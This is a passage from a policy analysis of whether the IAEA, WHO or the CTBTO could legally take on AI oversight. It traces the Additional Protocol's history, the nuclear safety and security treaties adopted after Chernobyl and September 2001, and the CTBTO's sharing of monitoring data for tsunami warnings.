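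The inspectors' rights in Article XII also fit the nuclear reading. They include the right to examine the design of "specialized equipment and facilities, including nuclear reactors". The English text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's law gazette, gives the agency these rights "to the extent relevant to the project or arrangement". That wording lets the agency leave out rights it does not need, but it does not add a right to test an AI model or read a data centre's logs.

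States could write a separate AI treaty that names the IAEA as inspector, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for nuclear material. That worked because nuclear material was already within the IAEA's remit. An AI treaty would bind the states that joined it, but could not expand the IAEA's Statute for dues-paying members that did not join. The Additional Protocol does not help, since the wider access it gives concerns nuclear activities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) avoids the problem by proposing a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development.

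If members disagreed about the Statute, they could take the dispute to the Court. Article XVII, as printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR, also lets the Board and the General Conference ask the Court for an opinion if the General Assembly authorises it. Like WHO, they may ask only about matters within the scope of the agency's activities, so the Court might refuse a question about AI, though a refusal would at least clarify the agency's legal position.

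The IAEA could do some AI work under its existing powers. Its safety standards could cover software that helps to run a reactor, for example. Safeguards under Article III.A.5 apply to "equipment" that the agency supplies, as well as to uranium. If the IAEA gave a member AI chips for simulating fusion reactions, it could check that nobody used them for military work. It would have no such power over chips that a company bought on the market. If those chips were in a data centre that ran on its own nuclear reactor, inspectors might visit the reactor but would have no authority to inspect the server hall.

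### What WHO's constitution covers

WHO's constitution gives it more room to cover AI. Article 1 makes health its objective, and the constitution defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. Article 2 lets WHO propose conventions and regulations, give advice and assistance on health, and take "all necessary action" to attain the objective. It also mentions mental health activities that affect "the harmony of human relations", which could cover research on chatbots as companions. But the Court considered the "all necessary action" clause in 1996 and still found that WHO's question fell outside the organization's powers, so the broad objective does not let WHO regulate every cause of ill health.

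Article 19 of WHO's constitution lets the World Health Assembly adopt conventions on any matter within WHO's competence by a two-thirds vote. Each convention binds only the members that accept it. The Assembly used this power in 2003 to adopt the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which requires governments to restrict the advertising and sale of a legal product because it harms health. That precedent is encouraging, because a similar convention could require governments to have AI models tested for their ability to help someone make a pathogen. Although blackouts also kill patients, a convention on models that threaten power grids or banks would be much harder to defend as within WHO's competence.

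WHO's stronger tool is the opt-out regulation, but Articles 21 and 22 of its Constitution let the World Health Assembly adopt these on only five subjects: measures against the international spread of disease; the naming of diseases, causes of death and public health practices; diagnostic procedures; the safety, purity and potency of medicines and similar products in international trade; and the advertising and labelling of such products. Software that finds tumours in X-rays could fall under diagnostic procedures, but a register of AI chips fits none of the five subjects. The International Health Regulations cover health events whatever their cause, so they could apply to an AI incident that made people ill across borders, but not to the theft of a model's weights.

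### What the test-ban treaty covers

The CTBTO has the least room of the three to extend its powers. Article IV of the test-ban treaty limits verification to the treaty's subject matter. On-site inspections may only be used to find out whether someone has carried out a forbidden explosion, and a data centre's heat and noise are not evidence of one.

The present Preparatory Commission depends on a different text, the signatories' 1996 founding resolution. Its job under the resolution is to prepare for the treaty to be carried out and for the first conference of its parties. The Commission can make agreements and has the legal capacity it needs for that job. It can use machine learning to sort seismic signals, for instance, because better analysis is part of building the monitoring system.

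A resolution of the signatories created the CTBTO's Preparatory Commission, so the signatories could in principle agree on another resolution that gave it more to do, without waiting for the test-ban treaty to enter into force. All of them would have a say, including the United States, China and Russia. But once the treaty took effect, the permanent organisation that replaced the Commission would have only the powers in the treaty.

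### Changing the charters

A charter amendment would remove most of these doubts. Article 73 of WHO's constitution, like the IAEA's Statute, requires a two-thirds vote and then acceptance by two-thirds of the members. WHO members must also receive the text at least six months before the Assembly considers it. As at the IAEA, an accepted amendment binds all members. Five sets of amendments to WHO's constitution were in force by 1994, most of them to enlarge its Executive Board. The 1994 amendment, which added one seat, took eight years to enter into force.

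The test-ban treaty has a stricter rule for amendments. Once it is in force, a majority of the parties must vote for an amendment at a special conference and none may vote against it, so a single opponent could stop the CTBTO from taking on AI. If the amendment passes, every state that voted for it must then ratify it.

The IAEA's recent record of amending its Statute is discouraging. On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, because the agency had gained many members and several regions wanted more places. The amendment is still not in force. It needs acceptance by 119 of the agency's 178 members, and by the mid-2020s a little over 60 had accepted it.

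Even 119 would not be enough, because the Board and the General Conference must also each approve, by 90 per cent of those voting, a list that assigns every member to a region. That reopens the question of where to put Israel, which its neighbours have kept out of the Middle East and South Asia group. An amendment that added AI to the Statute would not need such a list, but governments would have to agree to a far bigger change than eight extra Board seats.

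The charter would also have to avoid fixed numbers. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, and cite advice to revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months. Negotiators could write the general power into the charter and let the governing body set the figures, much as the IAEA Statute does with its list of fissionable materials.

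The table applies these readings to the six AI functions. "Allowed now" means the secretariat could do the work under the existing text if it had the money. "Protocol" includes any treaty or WHO convention that states join one by one. For the CTBTO, "amendment" assumes the signatories do not use the loophole of a new resolution. No court has ruled on any of the entries, and those marked "arguable" would probably face a legal challenge.

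| AI function | IAEA | WHO | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Allowed now for AI in nuclear work; amendment for frontier AI in general | Allowed now for effects on health; amendment for other risks | Allowed now for AI that analyses its own data; amendment for anything else |
| Technical standards | Governing-body decision for AI in nuclear safety; amendment for anything else | Governing-body decision for medical AI; protocol for duties on biological misuse (arguable); amendment for anything else | Allowed now for its own systems; amendment for anything else |
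| Incident reporting and alert | Governing-body decision for voluntary reports from nuclear sites; protocol to make them compulsory; amendment for other incidents | Allowed now if the incident causes a health event that may cross borders; amendment for other incidents | Amendment |
| Monitoring of compute | Amendment; protocol only on the broad reading of Article III.A.5 (arguable) | Amendment | Amendment |
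| Inspection of facilities and models | Amendment; protocol only on the broad reading of Article III.A.5 (arguable) | Protocol for tests of biological risk (arguable); amendment for anything else | Amendment |
| Assistance to states | Allowed now for AI in nuclear work; amendment for anything else | Allowed now for health services; amendment for anything else | Allowed now for training in its own methods; amendment for anything else |

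## How did the IAEA gain wider inspection powers without amending a treaty?

IAEA inspectors can now visit more places and ask for more information than in 1990, although the safeguards rules in the agency's Statute and the Non-Proliferation Treaty have not changed. The agency did this partly by reinterpreting its existing agreements with states, and partly by asking each state to sign another one, the Additional Protocol. The reform began because inspectors had missed a secret weapons programme.

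### The failure in Iraq

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a *comprehensive safeguards agreement* with the IAEA, under which the state declares its nuclear material and the agency checks the declaration. Before 1991, inspectors visited the plants that the state had listed and compared its records with the material they found. After the Gulf War that year, they discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had built hidden nuclear facilities alongside the declared ones.

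Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, compared the old system to a man who looks for his lost key under a street lamp because it is easier there. His remarks appear in the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995), which reprints parts of the Board's debates. Blix admitted the comparison was a little unfair, since there were many keys under the lamp and inspectors had to account for those too. But nobody had searched in the dark, and the agency needed four years to piece together what Iraq had done.

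The secretariat blamed this on practical limits rather than legal ones. The agreements already covered all of a state's nuclear material, including any that it should have declared and had not. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains that the Board therefore affirmed in February 1992 that the agency had both the right and the duty to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. The same month, the Board reinterpreted the rule that states had to supply the design of a new plant "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrived there. It decided that this meant as soon as the state chose to build, which could be years earlier. Neither decision changed the text of the agreements.

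### Programme 93+2

In June 1993 the Board asked for concrete proposals to strengthen safeguards. The secretariat responded that December with Programme 93+2, which it planned to complete in two years. Twenty member states took part directly, some by hosting trials. Canada, Sweden, Australia and Finland drafted trial versions of a much longer nuclear declaration, which took each country between three weeks and two months of one person's time. Finland also admitted inspectors at short notice, and Blix told the Board that the country had "survived" this without having to reveal commercial secrets.

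The secretariat also had to decide how far its existing powers went. If the agency had a duty to look for undeclared material, it might also have every power needed to do so, much as the International Court of Justice had reasoned about the UN in 1949. A stricter reading would allow only the powers that the agreements spelled out. The secretariat took a middle course, deciding to use the powers that the agreements stated or clearly implied and to ask states to consent to the rest. For example, the agreements allowed some unannounced inspections. An inspector who has to apply for a visa cannot arrive unannounced, so the secretariat inferred that states had to issue long-term or multiple-entry visas, or require none.

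Blix had good reason to be careful, because a safeguards agreement is a contract between the agency and a state. He told the Board that one side could not be the only judge of what the agreement meant. Brazil's governor said that new obligations "could not be the result of unilateral interpretations". South Africa, which had dismantled its own nuclear weapons, doubted the legal basis of many of the measures and wanted stronger guarantees of confidentiality. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, warned that the agency's approach might determine whether members would trust it with more verification tasks.

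By May 1995 the secretariat had sorted its proposals by legal authority. The examples below come from the list the IAEA gave its Board. "Strategic points" are the agreed places inside a plant where inspectors make routine checks.

| Subject | Allowed under existing agreements | Needed fresh consent |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Information on research that uses nuclear material | Information on nuclear fuel research that uses none |
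| Unannounced inspections | At strategic points | Elsewhere on a nuclear site |
| Environmental samples | Wherever inspectors already had access | Places that only the new access rights would open |
| Industry | Early designs of nuclear plants | Names of equipment makers, location of uranium mines, future plans |

In June 1995 the Board "took note" of the plan to start on the measures in the middle column and urged states to cooperate. Rockwood reads this as agreement with the secretariat's interpretation. The agreement was cautious, and the agency still depended on states to respond. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996) says that the secretariat sent a questionnaire about national accounting systems to 59 states and two regional bodies. The secretariat believed the agreements plainly entitled it to the answers, but only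 25 replies had arrived by the end of July 1996.

The other measures required a new legal text. The secretariat presented a draft protocol in December 1995 and a revised one two months later. Some governors still disagreed with parts of it, so in June 1996 the Board set up a drafting committee open to all members. Representatives of 61 states came to its first session. The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) on 15 May 1997.

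### What a state agrees to

A state that signs the protocol first sends the agency an expanded declaration. According to the US Congressional Research Service (2017), this covers research on the nuclear fuel cycle, every stage of that cycle from uranium mines to waste, and the manufacture and export of nuclear equipment. The state also describes its plans for the next ten years and every building on its nuclear sites. A workshop that makes parts for uranium centrifuges but never handles uranium would previously have been invisible to inspectors, but under the protocol the state has to declare it.

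The agency can then ask for *complementary access*, meaning visits beyond its ordinary inspections. It may do so to make sure that a site contains no undeclared material, or to settle a question about the declaration. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the agency must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. For certain visits at declared nuclear facilities two hours is enough, and in exceptional circumstances it can be less. The negotiators also barred the agency from checking the declaration "mechanistically or systematically", so it needs a reason for each visit.

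Environmental sampling is especially useful for finding hidden nuclear work. Inspectors wipe surfaces or collect soil, and a laboratory looks for traces of uranium or plutonium. In 1995 the secretariat expected its first programme of 500 samples a year to cost about $2.6 million. The protocol extends sampling to any location the agency names, including places the state never declared. This falls short of a right to enter any building, because a state that cannot let inspectors in only has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at a nearby location or by other means.

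Under *managed access*, the state can cover equipment, switch off screens or keep inspectors to an agreed route to protect commercial information, physical security or knowledge that would help someone build a bomb. It cannot use these arrangements to stop the agency from reaching a conclusion about undeclared material. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US research group, notes that the protocol also requires states to give inspectors multiple-entry visas within a month, valid for at least a year.

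### Who accepted it

Australia was the first state to bring a protocol into force, in December 1997. By 30 June 2025, 144 states had one in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) records that Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, which would bring the total to 146.

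Even with a protocol in force, the agency evaluates the state as a whole before it draws what it calls the *broader conclusion*, that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. According to the European Union, the agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63.

The holdouts include several states with significant nuclear programmes or ambitions. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil objects to making a voluntary measure the standard for everyone. Egypt has also stayed out. Algeria signed in 2018 but had not brought its protocol into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

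Saudi Arabia may get American nuclear technology without signing the Additional Protocol. The two governments signed a cooperation agreement and a bilateral safeguards agreement in July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements* (2026). *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes a safeguards text with the protocol's notice periods of two and 24 hours, but only for declared sites. Inspectors in Iraq were also limited to declared sites, and Iraq hid its nuclear programme from them.

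Iran shows how easily a state can take back access it never made permanent. It agreed to apply the protocol under the 2015 nuclear deal, but only provisionally, and never ratified it. The United States left the deal in 2018. According to ABC 17 News, Iran wrote to the agency on 15 February 2021 that it would stop applying the protocol on 23 February. Since 2025 the agency has also lost access to much of what Iran had declared. Blix had warned of this problem in 1995, arguing that the agency needed something more stable than voluntary permission.

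### The dispute over the state-level concept

The agency later changed how it used its existing powers. Inspectors had traditionally treated plants of the same type much the same in every country. Under the *state-level concept*, analysts work out the paths by which a particular country could obtain material for a bomb and how long each would take. The agency then concentrates its inspections on short paths and sensitive material. A path of two years or less counts as "near term", and one of five years or more as "long term".

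From about 2012, Russia and several other states accused the secretariat of widening its powers without the Board's approval. They worried that officials would judge countries subjectively, perhaps using intelligence from rival governments. The IAEA (2014) replied that the concept did not add any rights or obligations or change how existing ones were interpreted. It promised to consult states when drawing up their inspection plans, and kept the 53 plans it already had.

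The secretariat was right that inspectors could still do only what each agreement allowed. But the critics were also right that inspections had changed, because two states with identical agreements can now face different amounts of inspection, and the secretariat decides how much. Its methods have since become more standardised. The IAEA reported in 2025 that experts from member states had helped define how long a hidden plant would take to process enough material for a weapon. Russia was among the states that provided support. By then the IAEA had used the new method to draw up or update plans for 45 states, and the expected number of visits had stayed the same or fallen for almost all of them.

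An AI inspectorate would probably face the same complaint sooner. It could not test every model or visit every data centre, so its staff would have to choose which to inspect, and a government whose companies received most of the visits would want to know who had authorised the selection criteria. It would be safer for the members to approve those criteria before the first inspection.

### What an AI protocol would contain

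An AI protocol on the same pattern would first require states to declare their large data centres, the chips in them, and any large training runs under way or planned. States would also report who makes and exports advanced chips, much as they now report the makers of centrifuge parts.

The access rules would need more work. 24 hours' notice makes sense for a uranium plant, since nobody can move the plant overnight and traces of uranium are hard to clean away. But a developer could copy a model to another country and delete the original well within that time. The protocol would therefore have to require operators to keep tamper-resistant records of what their chips had done, so that inspectors had something to examine.

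Managed access looks easier to copy. A company could let inspectors run agreed tests on a model without handing over its weights, or show them logs with customers' names removed. But negotiators would have to decide which restrictions would make an inspection worthless. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons because it might expose proprietary information. They expect governments to accept openness about AI roughly in proportion to how dangerous they think it is.

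Most of the sites would also belong to private companies, an issue that has already arisen under the nuclear protocol. Under the American law reproduced by Counsel Stack, inspectors may have complementary access only after the US government has given the site's owner or operator written notice. A similar law could require an AI company to admit inspectors even though the company itself had not signed any agreement.

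An AI protocol would also need an agreement to attach to. Rockwood explains that a state can have an Additional Protocol only if it also has a safeguards agreement, and lawyers read the two as a single document. Every right in the protocol helps the agency check the state's earlier promise to keep its nuclear material out of weapons. States have made the IAEA no comparable promise about AI. Adding an AI protocol to a nuclear agreement would also conflict with the Statute's limits on subject matter. Governments would have to agree on what AI developers may not do, or at least on what states must disclose, before they could agree on how inspectors would check it.

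The precedent therefore offers less support for extending the IAEA's mandate to AI than it may seem to. Programme 93+2 gave the agency better ways to do a job it already had. Its lawyers could argue from the words "all nuclear material" in the existing agreements, and they still asked for consent for measures those words did not cover. They would have no such wording to rely on for AI. The Group of 77's warning also applies, because members that suspected the agency of stretching its nuclear powers would be unlikely to trust it with a second subject.

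The protocol is also least demanding for the countries that matter most for AI. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements must accept the whole model text if they sign, while states with nuclear weapons may choose which measures to accept. The United States accepted the full text but reserved the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance. China accepted only some of the measures. If an AI protocol copied this arrangement, the two leading AI powers could exclude their most advanced laboratories.

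The agency's preparation for the reform would be easier to apply to AI. Without a treaty, a few willing governments could draft trial declarations of their data centres, as Canada and Finland did for their nuclear programmes, and find out what the work costs and which secrets it puts at risk.

### Thirty-five years

The Board took about six years after the discoveries in Iraq to approve a text, although almost nobody disputed that the old system had failed. Another 28 years passed before 144 states had a protocol in force. Dozens of states still have none, more than 35 years after the discoveries.

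An AI protocol could be useful with far fewer members, since only a few countries have enough advanced chips to train a frontier model. But even six years is a long time in AI. If training costs keep falling at the rate that Ho and colleagues cite, a threshold written at the start of talks would miss most of the models it was meant to catch by the time the talks ended. The nuclear protocol partly addresses this problem through its annexes, which list the activities and equipment that states must report. The Board can amend those lists on the advice of government experts, and the changes take effect four months later without new ratification.

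## How did the IAEA take on nuclear safety and security after Chernobyl and September 2001?

After both the Chernobyl accident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, the IAEA gained a good deal of work but very little power to compel anyone. Governments adopted two new treaties within five months of the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. The IAEA's Board approved a programme against nuclear terrorism a little over six months after the 2001 attacks. Governments were slower to act after inspectors missed Iraq's weapons programme, taking about six years to approve a remedy.

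### Two treaties in five months

The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours about Chernobyl. It admitted to an accident only after staff at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (Nilsson, 2025) recounts that governments recognised they had lacked information about the accident, and that some countries could not deal with a large release of radiation alone. They wrote one treaty for each problem. The negotiators could draw on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had issued on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The IAEA General Conference adopted both treaties on 26 September 1986.

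The Early Notification Convention requires a government to report a nuclear accident to the IAEA and to any country the accident may physically affect, and the agency passes the information on. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. The Assistance Convention sets out how a country can ask for help and how others can provide it.

The negotiators made it easy for the treaties to take effect. The Early Notification Convention needed the consent of only three states. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) records that three gave it on the first day, so the treaty was in force a month later. The Assistance Convention took effect in February 1987. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* reports 136 parties to the Early Notification Convention, including WHO.

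The IAEA's Statute already covered this work, because Article III gives the agency the task of setting safety standards. Even the Group of 77, which was wary of the agency's new safeguards powers in the 1990s, accepts this basis. Its *G-77 and China Statement during the IAEA June Board of Governors* (2021) supports promoting safety standards "in line with Article III". But the bloc also holds that responsibility for nuclear safety rests entirely with each state, a position it repeated in March 2026 (Group of 77, 2026).

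Governments took much longer to agree on rules for running reactors. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it took effect in October 1996. Each party writes a report on the safety of its civil nuclear power plants, and the other parties read it, send questions and discuss it at a meeting every three years. The IAEA runs the meetings but has no right under the convention to send inspectors to check the reports. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment to tighten the rules on plant design. The parties could not agree on it and in February 2015 adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

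Outside experts visit plants only by invitation. Since 1982 the agency has organised safety review missions, in which foreign specialists compare a plant's operation with IAEA standards and recommend improvements. After Chernobyl it also set up an emergency response unit, which became the Incident and Emergency Centre in 2005. In *The IAEA and Nuclear Security*, Boureston and Semmel (2010) describe a 24-hour service that helps countries prepare for radiation emergencies and coordinates the response when one happens.

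### From September 2001 to the Nuclear Security Fund

On 21 September 2001, ten days after the attacks on the United States, the IAEA's General Conference asked Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to review all the agency's work relevant to preventing nuclear terrorism. The vote was unanimous, according to UN News' *IAEA conference presses for greater protection against nuclear terrorism* (2001). But in the resolution, printed in the IAEA's *Measures to Improve the Security of Nuclear Materials and Other Radioactive Materials* (2001), the conference also noted that responsibility for physical protection within a state "rests entirely with that State".

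The IAEA had worked for decades on physical protection, which means guarding nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage. It published its first recommendations in the 1970s, its members adopted a convention on the subject in 1979, and it began sending advisory missions in the 1990s. By 2001 it also kept a database of smuggling incidents. ElBaradei could therefore present most of his new plan as an expansion of existing work.

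ElBaradei reported to the Board on 30 November 2001. The IAEA's *Summary of Report on Protection Against Nuclear Terrorism* (2001) leaves preventing the theft of nuclear weapons to the states that own them, though it offers them advice. The Board told him to carry out the activities it had already approved where he had the money. In January 2002 he appointed an advisory group on security. The Board approved a larger plan "in principle" on 19 March, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *IAEA Action Plan to Guard Against Nuclear Terrorism* (2002).

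The agency estimated that the plan would cost $12 million a year, with another $20 million a year for urgent security upgrades. Members disagreed about how to pay for it, so the Board decided to rely on voluntary contributions. ElBaradei created the Nuclear Security Fund to receive them. The IAEA announced the first pledges on the day of the decision, including $1 million from the United States, $500,000 from Japan and €14,000 from Slovenia. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, had already pledged $1.2 million.

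By August 2002 the agency had received only $3.4 million. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security* (2002) reports that by then experts had advised Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Lithuania and Romania on physical protection, and the agency had helped Georgia recover two large abandoned radioactive sources. Apart from one planned meeting of consultants, it had no money for work on the security of radioactive material in transport.

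### An amendment that took 11 years to enter into force

Binding rules came much more slowly. The 1979 convention required states to protect nuclear material only during international transport. Work on strengthening it began in 1999, before the attacks, and the parties adopted an amendment in July 2005. The amendment also requires states to protect material in domestic use, storage and transport, and to protect nuclear facilities from sabotage.

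In May 2001 an expert meeting listed what the amendment should exclude. States would not have to report to other countries on their security, undergo peer review, follow the IAEA's recommendations or accept international oversight. Military material would also stay outside the convention. The draft still contained all these exclusions in August 2002, so even the September 2001 attacks had not persuaded governments to accept outside checks.

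The amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the convention's parties and took effect only in May 2016. Nilsson counted 137 parties to it in April 2025, compared with 165 for the original convention. The agency still cannot require a country to have a nuclear security system or verify that it works. According to Boureston and Semmel, safeguards inspectors who noticed a security weakness at a plant would have no legal authority to report it.

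Countries can invite an advisory mission, but many never do. Findlay (2019), in *The IAEA's Role in Nuclear Security Since 2016*, counts 84 physical protection missions to 50 states since 1996, so fewer than a third of members had hosted one. Some larger states decline them, and the agency struggles to find enough qualified experts.

### Who pays for security

The term "nuclear security" does not appear in the IAEA's Statute, and the Group of 77 has used this to oppose funding security work from members' regular dues. The agency's external auditor thought the threat of nuclear terrorism warranted predictable money from the regular budget. In response, the Group of 77 (2009) told the agency's budget committee that security was "NOT a statutory function" and that voluntary funding was therefore justified.

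The bloc's larger concern was technical cooperation, the programme through which developing countries get nuclear technology for medicine, farming and other uses. That programme also depends on voluntary contributions, although promoting peaceful uses is one of the agency's founding purposes. The Group of 77 called it discriminatory to move security into the regular budget while leaving technical cooperation funded by voluntary contributions. It also opposed setting each member's share of voluntary contributions, because this would make everyone pay for "the priorities of a few". ElBaradei had tried to prevent this dispute in 2002 by promising that security would not take money from existing priorities such as food, health and water.

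Voluntary contributions still pay for most of the security work. In 2009 the regular budget supplied less than $1.5 million of the roughly $36.7 million available, or about 4 per cent. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) assigns nuclear security €7.3 million from the regular budget in 2026 and relies on donors for €43.0 million, about 85 per cent of the total. The safety of nuclear installations, which has a firmer basis in the Statute, gets €12.2 million from the regular budget and needs €8.0 million from donors, excluding technical cooperation money.

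Findlay wrote in 2019 that members had largely settled their disagreement over whether security was a core function, but they still disagree about who should pay for it. In April 2025 the Group of 77 (2025) again insisted that security be funded only by voluntary contributions, and warned that security concerns should not hamper the transfer of nuclear technology. Some richer members also prefer voluntary funding. Carlson and Tilemann (2026) describe governments that hold down the regular budget and then pay separately for the programmes they consider vital.

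Donors often restrict their money to particular projects or countries, which makes planning difficult. Findlay also reports that staff paid from the fund can have only two-year contracts, so the agency keeps losing experienced people. If the IAEA paid for AI specialists in the same way, it would probably find them even harder to keep.

### Would an AI accident widen the mandate again?

Both expansions followed a shock that alarmed governments worldwide, and both concerned material and facilities the agency already dealt with. Most of the new functions were advisory, so governments gave up little control. The regular budget funded much of the safety work, and a small group of donors funded the security work. It also helped that the agency already had guidelines on accidents in 1986 and a security programme in 2001.

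Two successful cases cannot prove that these conditions are sufficient, but the slower cases suggest that the work's advisory status mattered a great deal. Fukushima was a severe shock and nuclear safety was clearly within the Statute, yet governments still refused a binding amendment.

An AI accident at a nuclear plant could meet all the conditions. Suppose an AI tool misread a reactor's cooling data, the operators followed its advice, and radiation crossed a border. The Early Notification Convention would already require the government to report the release, whatever its cause. The IAEA could then write guidance on such tools and offer to review how other plants used them. The Statute would cover this work, and countries with nuclear plants would have an obvious reason to fund it.

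If an AI agent shut down the power grids of several countries that had no nuclear plants, governments would be alarmed but might take weeks to agree on the cause. Swedish instruments could detect fallout from Chernobyl without Soviet help, whereas investigators of an AI accident might need logs that only the developer had. Donors, perhaps including AI companies, might offer money for an IAEA programme. But under rules that the General Conference approved in 2001, the Director General must refer any conditional contributions to the Board. The Group of 77 also wants the agency to refuse contributions for work that members have not mandated.

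In 2001 governments could ask the IAEA to help stop terrorists from stealing uranium because it already advised them on guarding it. An extension to AI would lack this link to existing work, since the agency has no comparable experience with power grids or general-purpose AI models.

Governments could still copy the 1986 approach in a separate treaty. An early notification convention for AI could require them to warn each other about a stolen model or an agent out of control, and could take effect after only three ratifications. But it would be of limited use until the countries with the leading AI laboratories joined. If it followed the nuclear precedent closely, it would also let each government decide how its laboratories prevent such incidents.

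### AI inside nuclear facilities

The IAEA already works on AI in the nuclear industry. In December 2025 it held its first symposium on AI and nuclear energy, for which 252 organisations registered, including 23 nuclear operators and 13 AI and technology companies. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Grossi told the meeting that AI can help predict when equipment needs maintenance, simulate accidents and search hours of safeguards footage. Much of the event concerned nuclear power for data centres.

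The agency has also invited research organisations to join a project on protecting AI systems at nuclear facilities from attack. Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* reports that participants will look for vulnerabilities and develop protective measures and training. In June 2026 Russia asked the secretariat to consider a technical working group on AI in nuclear energy, according to the Russian news agency Prime. Russia's request suggests that even a government suspicious of the secretariat's safeguards methods can accept AI work limited to the nuclear industry.

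Nilsson, who directed the IAEA's Office of Nuclear Security from 2002 to 2011, asks whether existing treaties cover the risks AI poses to nuclear security. An intruder might use AI to forge the biometric data that opens a secure door, or to estimate how quickly guards would respond. False information could distort a country's assessment of the attackers its plants must withstand. Nilsson is more doubtful that a drone could get through a plant's successive barriers and sabotage it, but wants experts to study the possibility.

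She sees no need for a new treaty. The 2005 amendment does not mention AI or set specific rules for computer security, but under its principles, states should base protection on the current threat, use several layers of defence and assure the quality of their systems. She considers these principles general enough to cover AI. She adds that the technology would have moved on by the time a convention was revised. The 2005 amendment took 11 years to enter into force after it was adopted.

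But plant operators need more than a general principle to know how to test an AI tool. When Nilsson wrote, the IAEA had produced 48 guidance documents on nuclear security, three of them on computer security, and none dealt specifically with AI. She recommends that the agency revise its guidance to help operators authenticate information and detect tampering with software. She also wants review missions to examine how plants manage AI, and the agency to work more closely with the standards bodies ISO and IEC. The agency could do all of this under its present mandate, though countries would remain free to ignore the guidance and decline the missions.

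The split between safety and security could complicate this work. An AI tool that misreads a sensor is a safety problem if its designers trained it badly, but a security problem if someone tampered with its training data. The IAEA handles security in a separate division and pays for it mostly with donors' money. Operators may not know at first which problem they have. The Group of 77 nevertheless objects to merging safety, security and safeguards in the design of nuclear plants, especially small modular reactors, which Grossi promotes as a power source for data centres.

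Under the notification treaty, a government must report a radioactive release that could affect another country. The treaty does not require anyone to report an AI error that operators catch before it causes a release, even if other plants use the same software.

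## How did sensors built to detect nuclear tests come to serve tsunami warning?

After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, the members of the CTBTO's Preparatory Commission agreed to let tsunami warning centres receive data that the Commission's sensors were already collecting. This was easier than what the IAEA faced after Chernobyl and the September 2001 attacks, when it needed new treaties or donors' money for most of the work it took on.

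### The network

A nuclear explosion underground shakes the surrounding rock, one in the sea sends sound through the water for thousands of kilometres, and one in the air produces infrasound, which is too low for people to hear. The International Monitoring System has sensors for all three, and other stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The seismic and sound sensors can locate an explosion, but radioactive traces are the best proof that it was nuclear. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives these figures for the end of 2025:

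| Type | What it records | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Shaking of the ground, sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Shaking of the ground, normally sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles, and at some stations gases | 80 | 73 |

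That makes 293 certified stations out of 321, in addition to the laboratories that analyse air samples. Satellite, cellular and land links carry the data to the International Data Centre in Vienna in near real time. Software there combines signals from different stations into a list of probable events, which analysts check and correct before publishing it as a bulletin. In 2025 the Commission's technical working group approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, to produce the initial list. The centre sends both the raw data and its own analysis to the signatories, about 36 gigabytes a day in all. Each government, not the centre, decides whether an event was a nuclear test.

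Much of the difficulty of verifying a nuclear test ban lies in telling underground explosions from earthquakes. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban and the United States wanted seven, because seismologists could not always distinguish the two. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. A network that could verify a complete ban therefore had to be very good at recording earthquakes, and tsunami warning centres need the same capability.

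### December 2004

Before the tsunami, only governments that had signed the test-ban treaty could receive current data. The treaty obliges the secretariat to make all data available to all states parties. According to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning*, some members thought this ruled out sharing data with anyone else, while the United States and others pointed out that the treaty did not forbid it. In 2002 the Commission agreed to give old seismic data, but not current data, to the International Seismological Centre, a British non-governmental organisation. Members had also discussed using infrasound to warn airlines of volcanic eruptions, but had made little progress.

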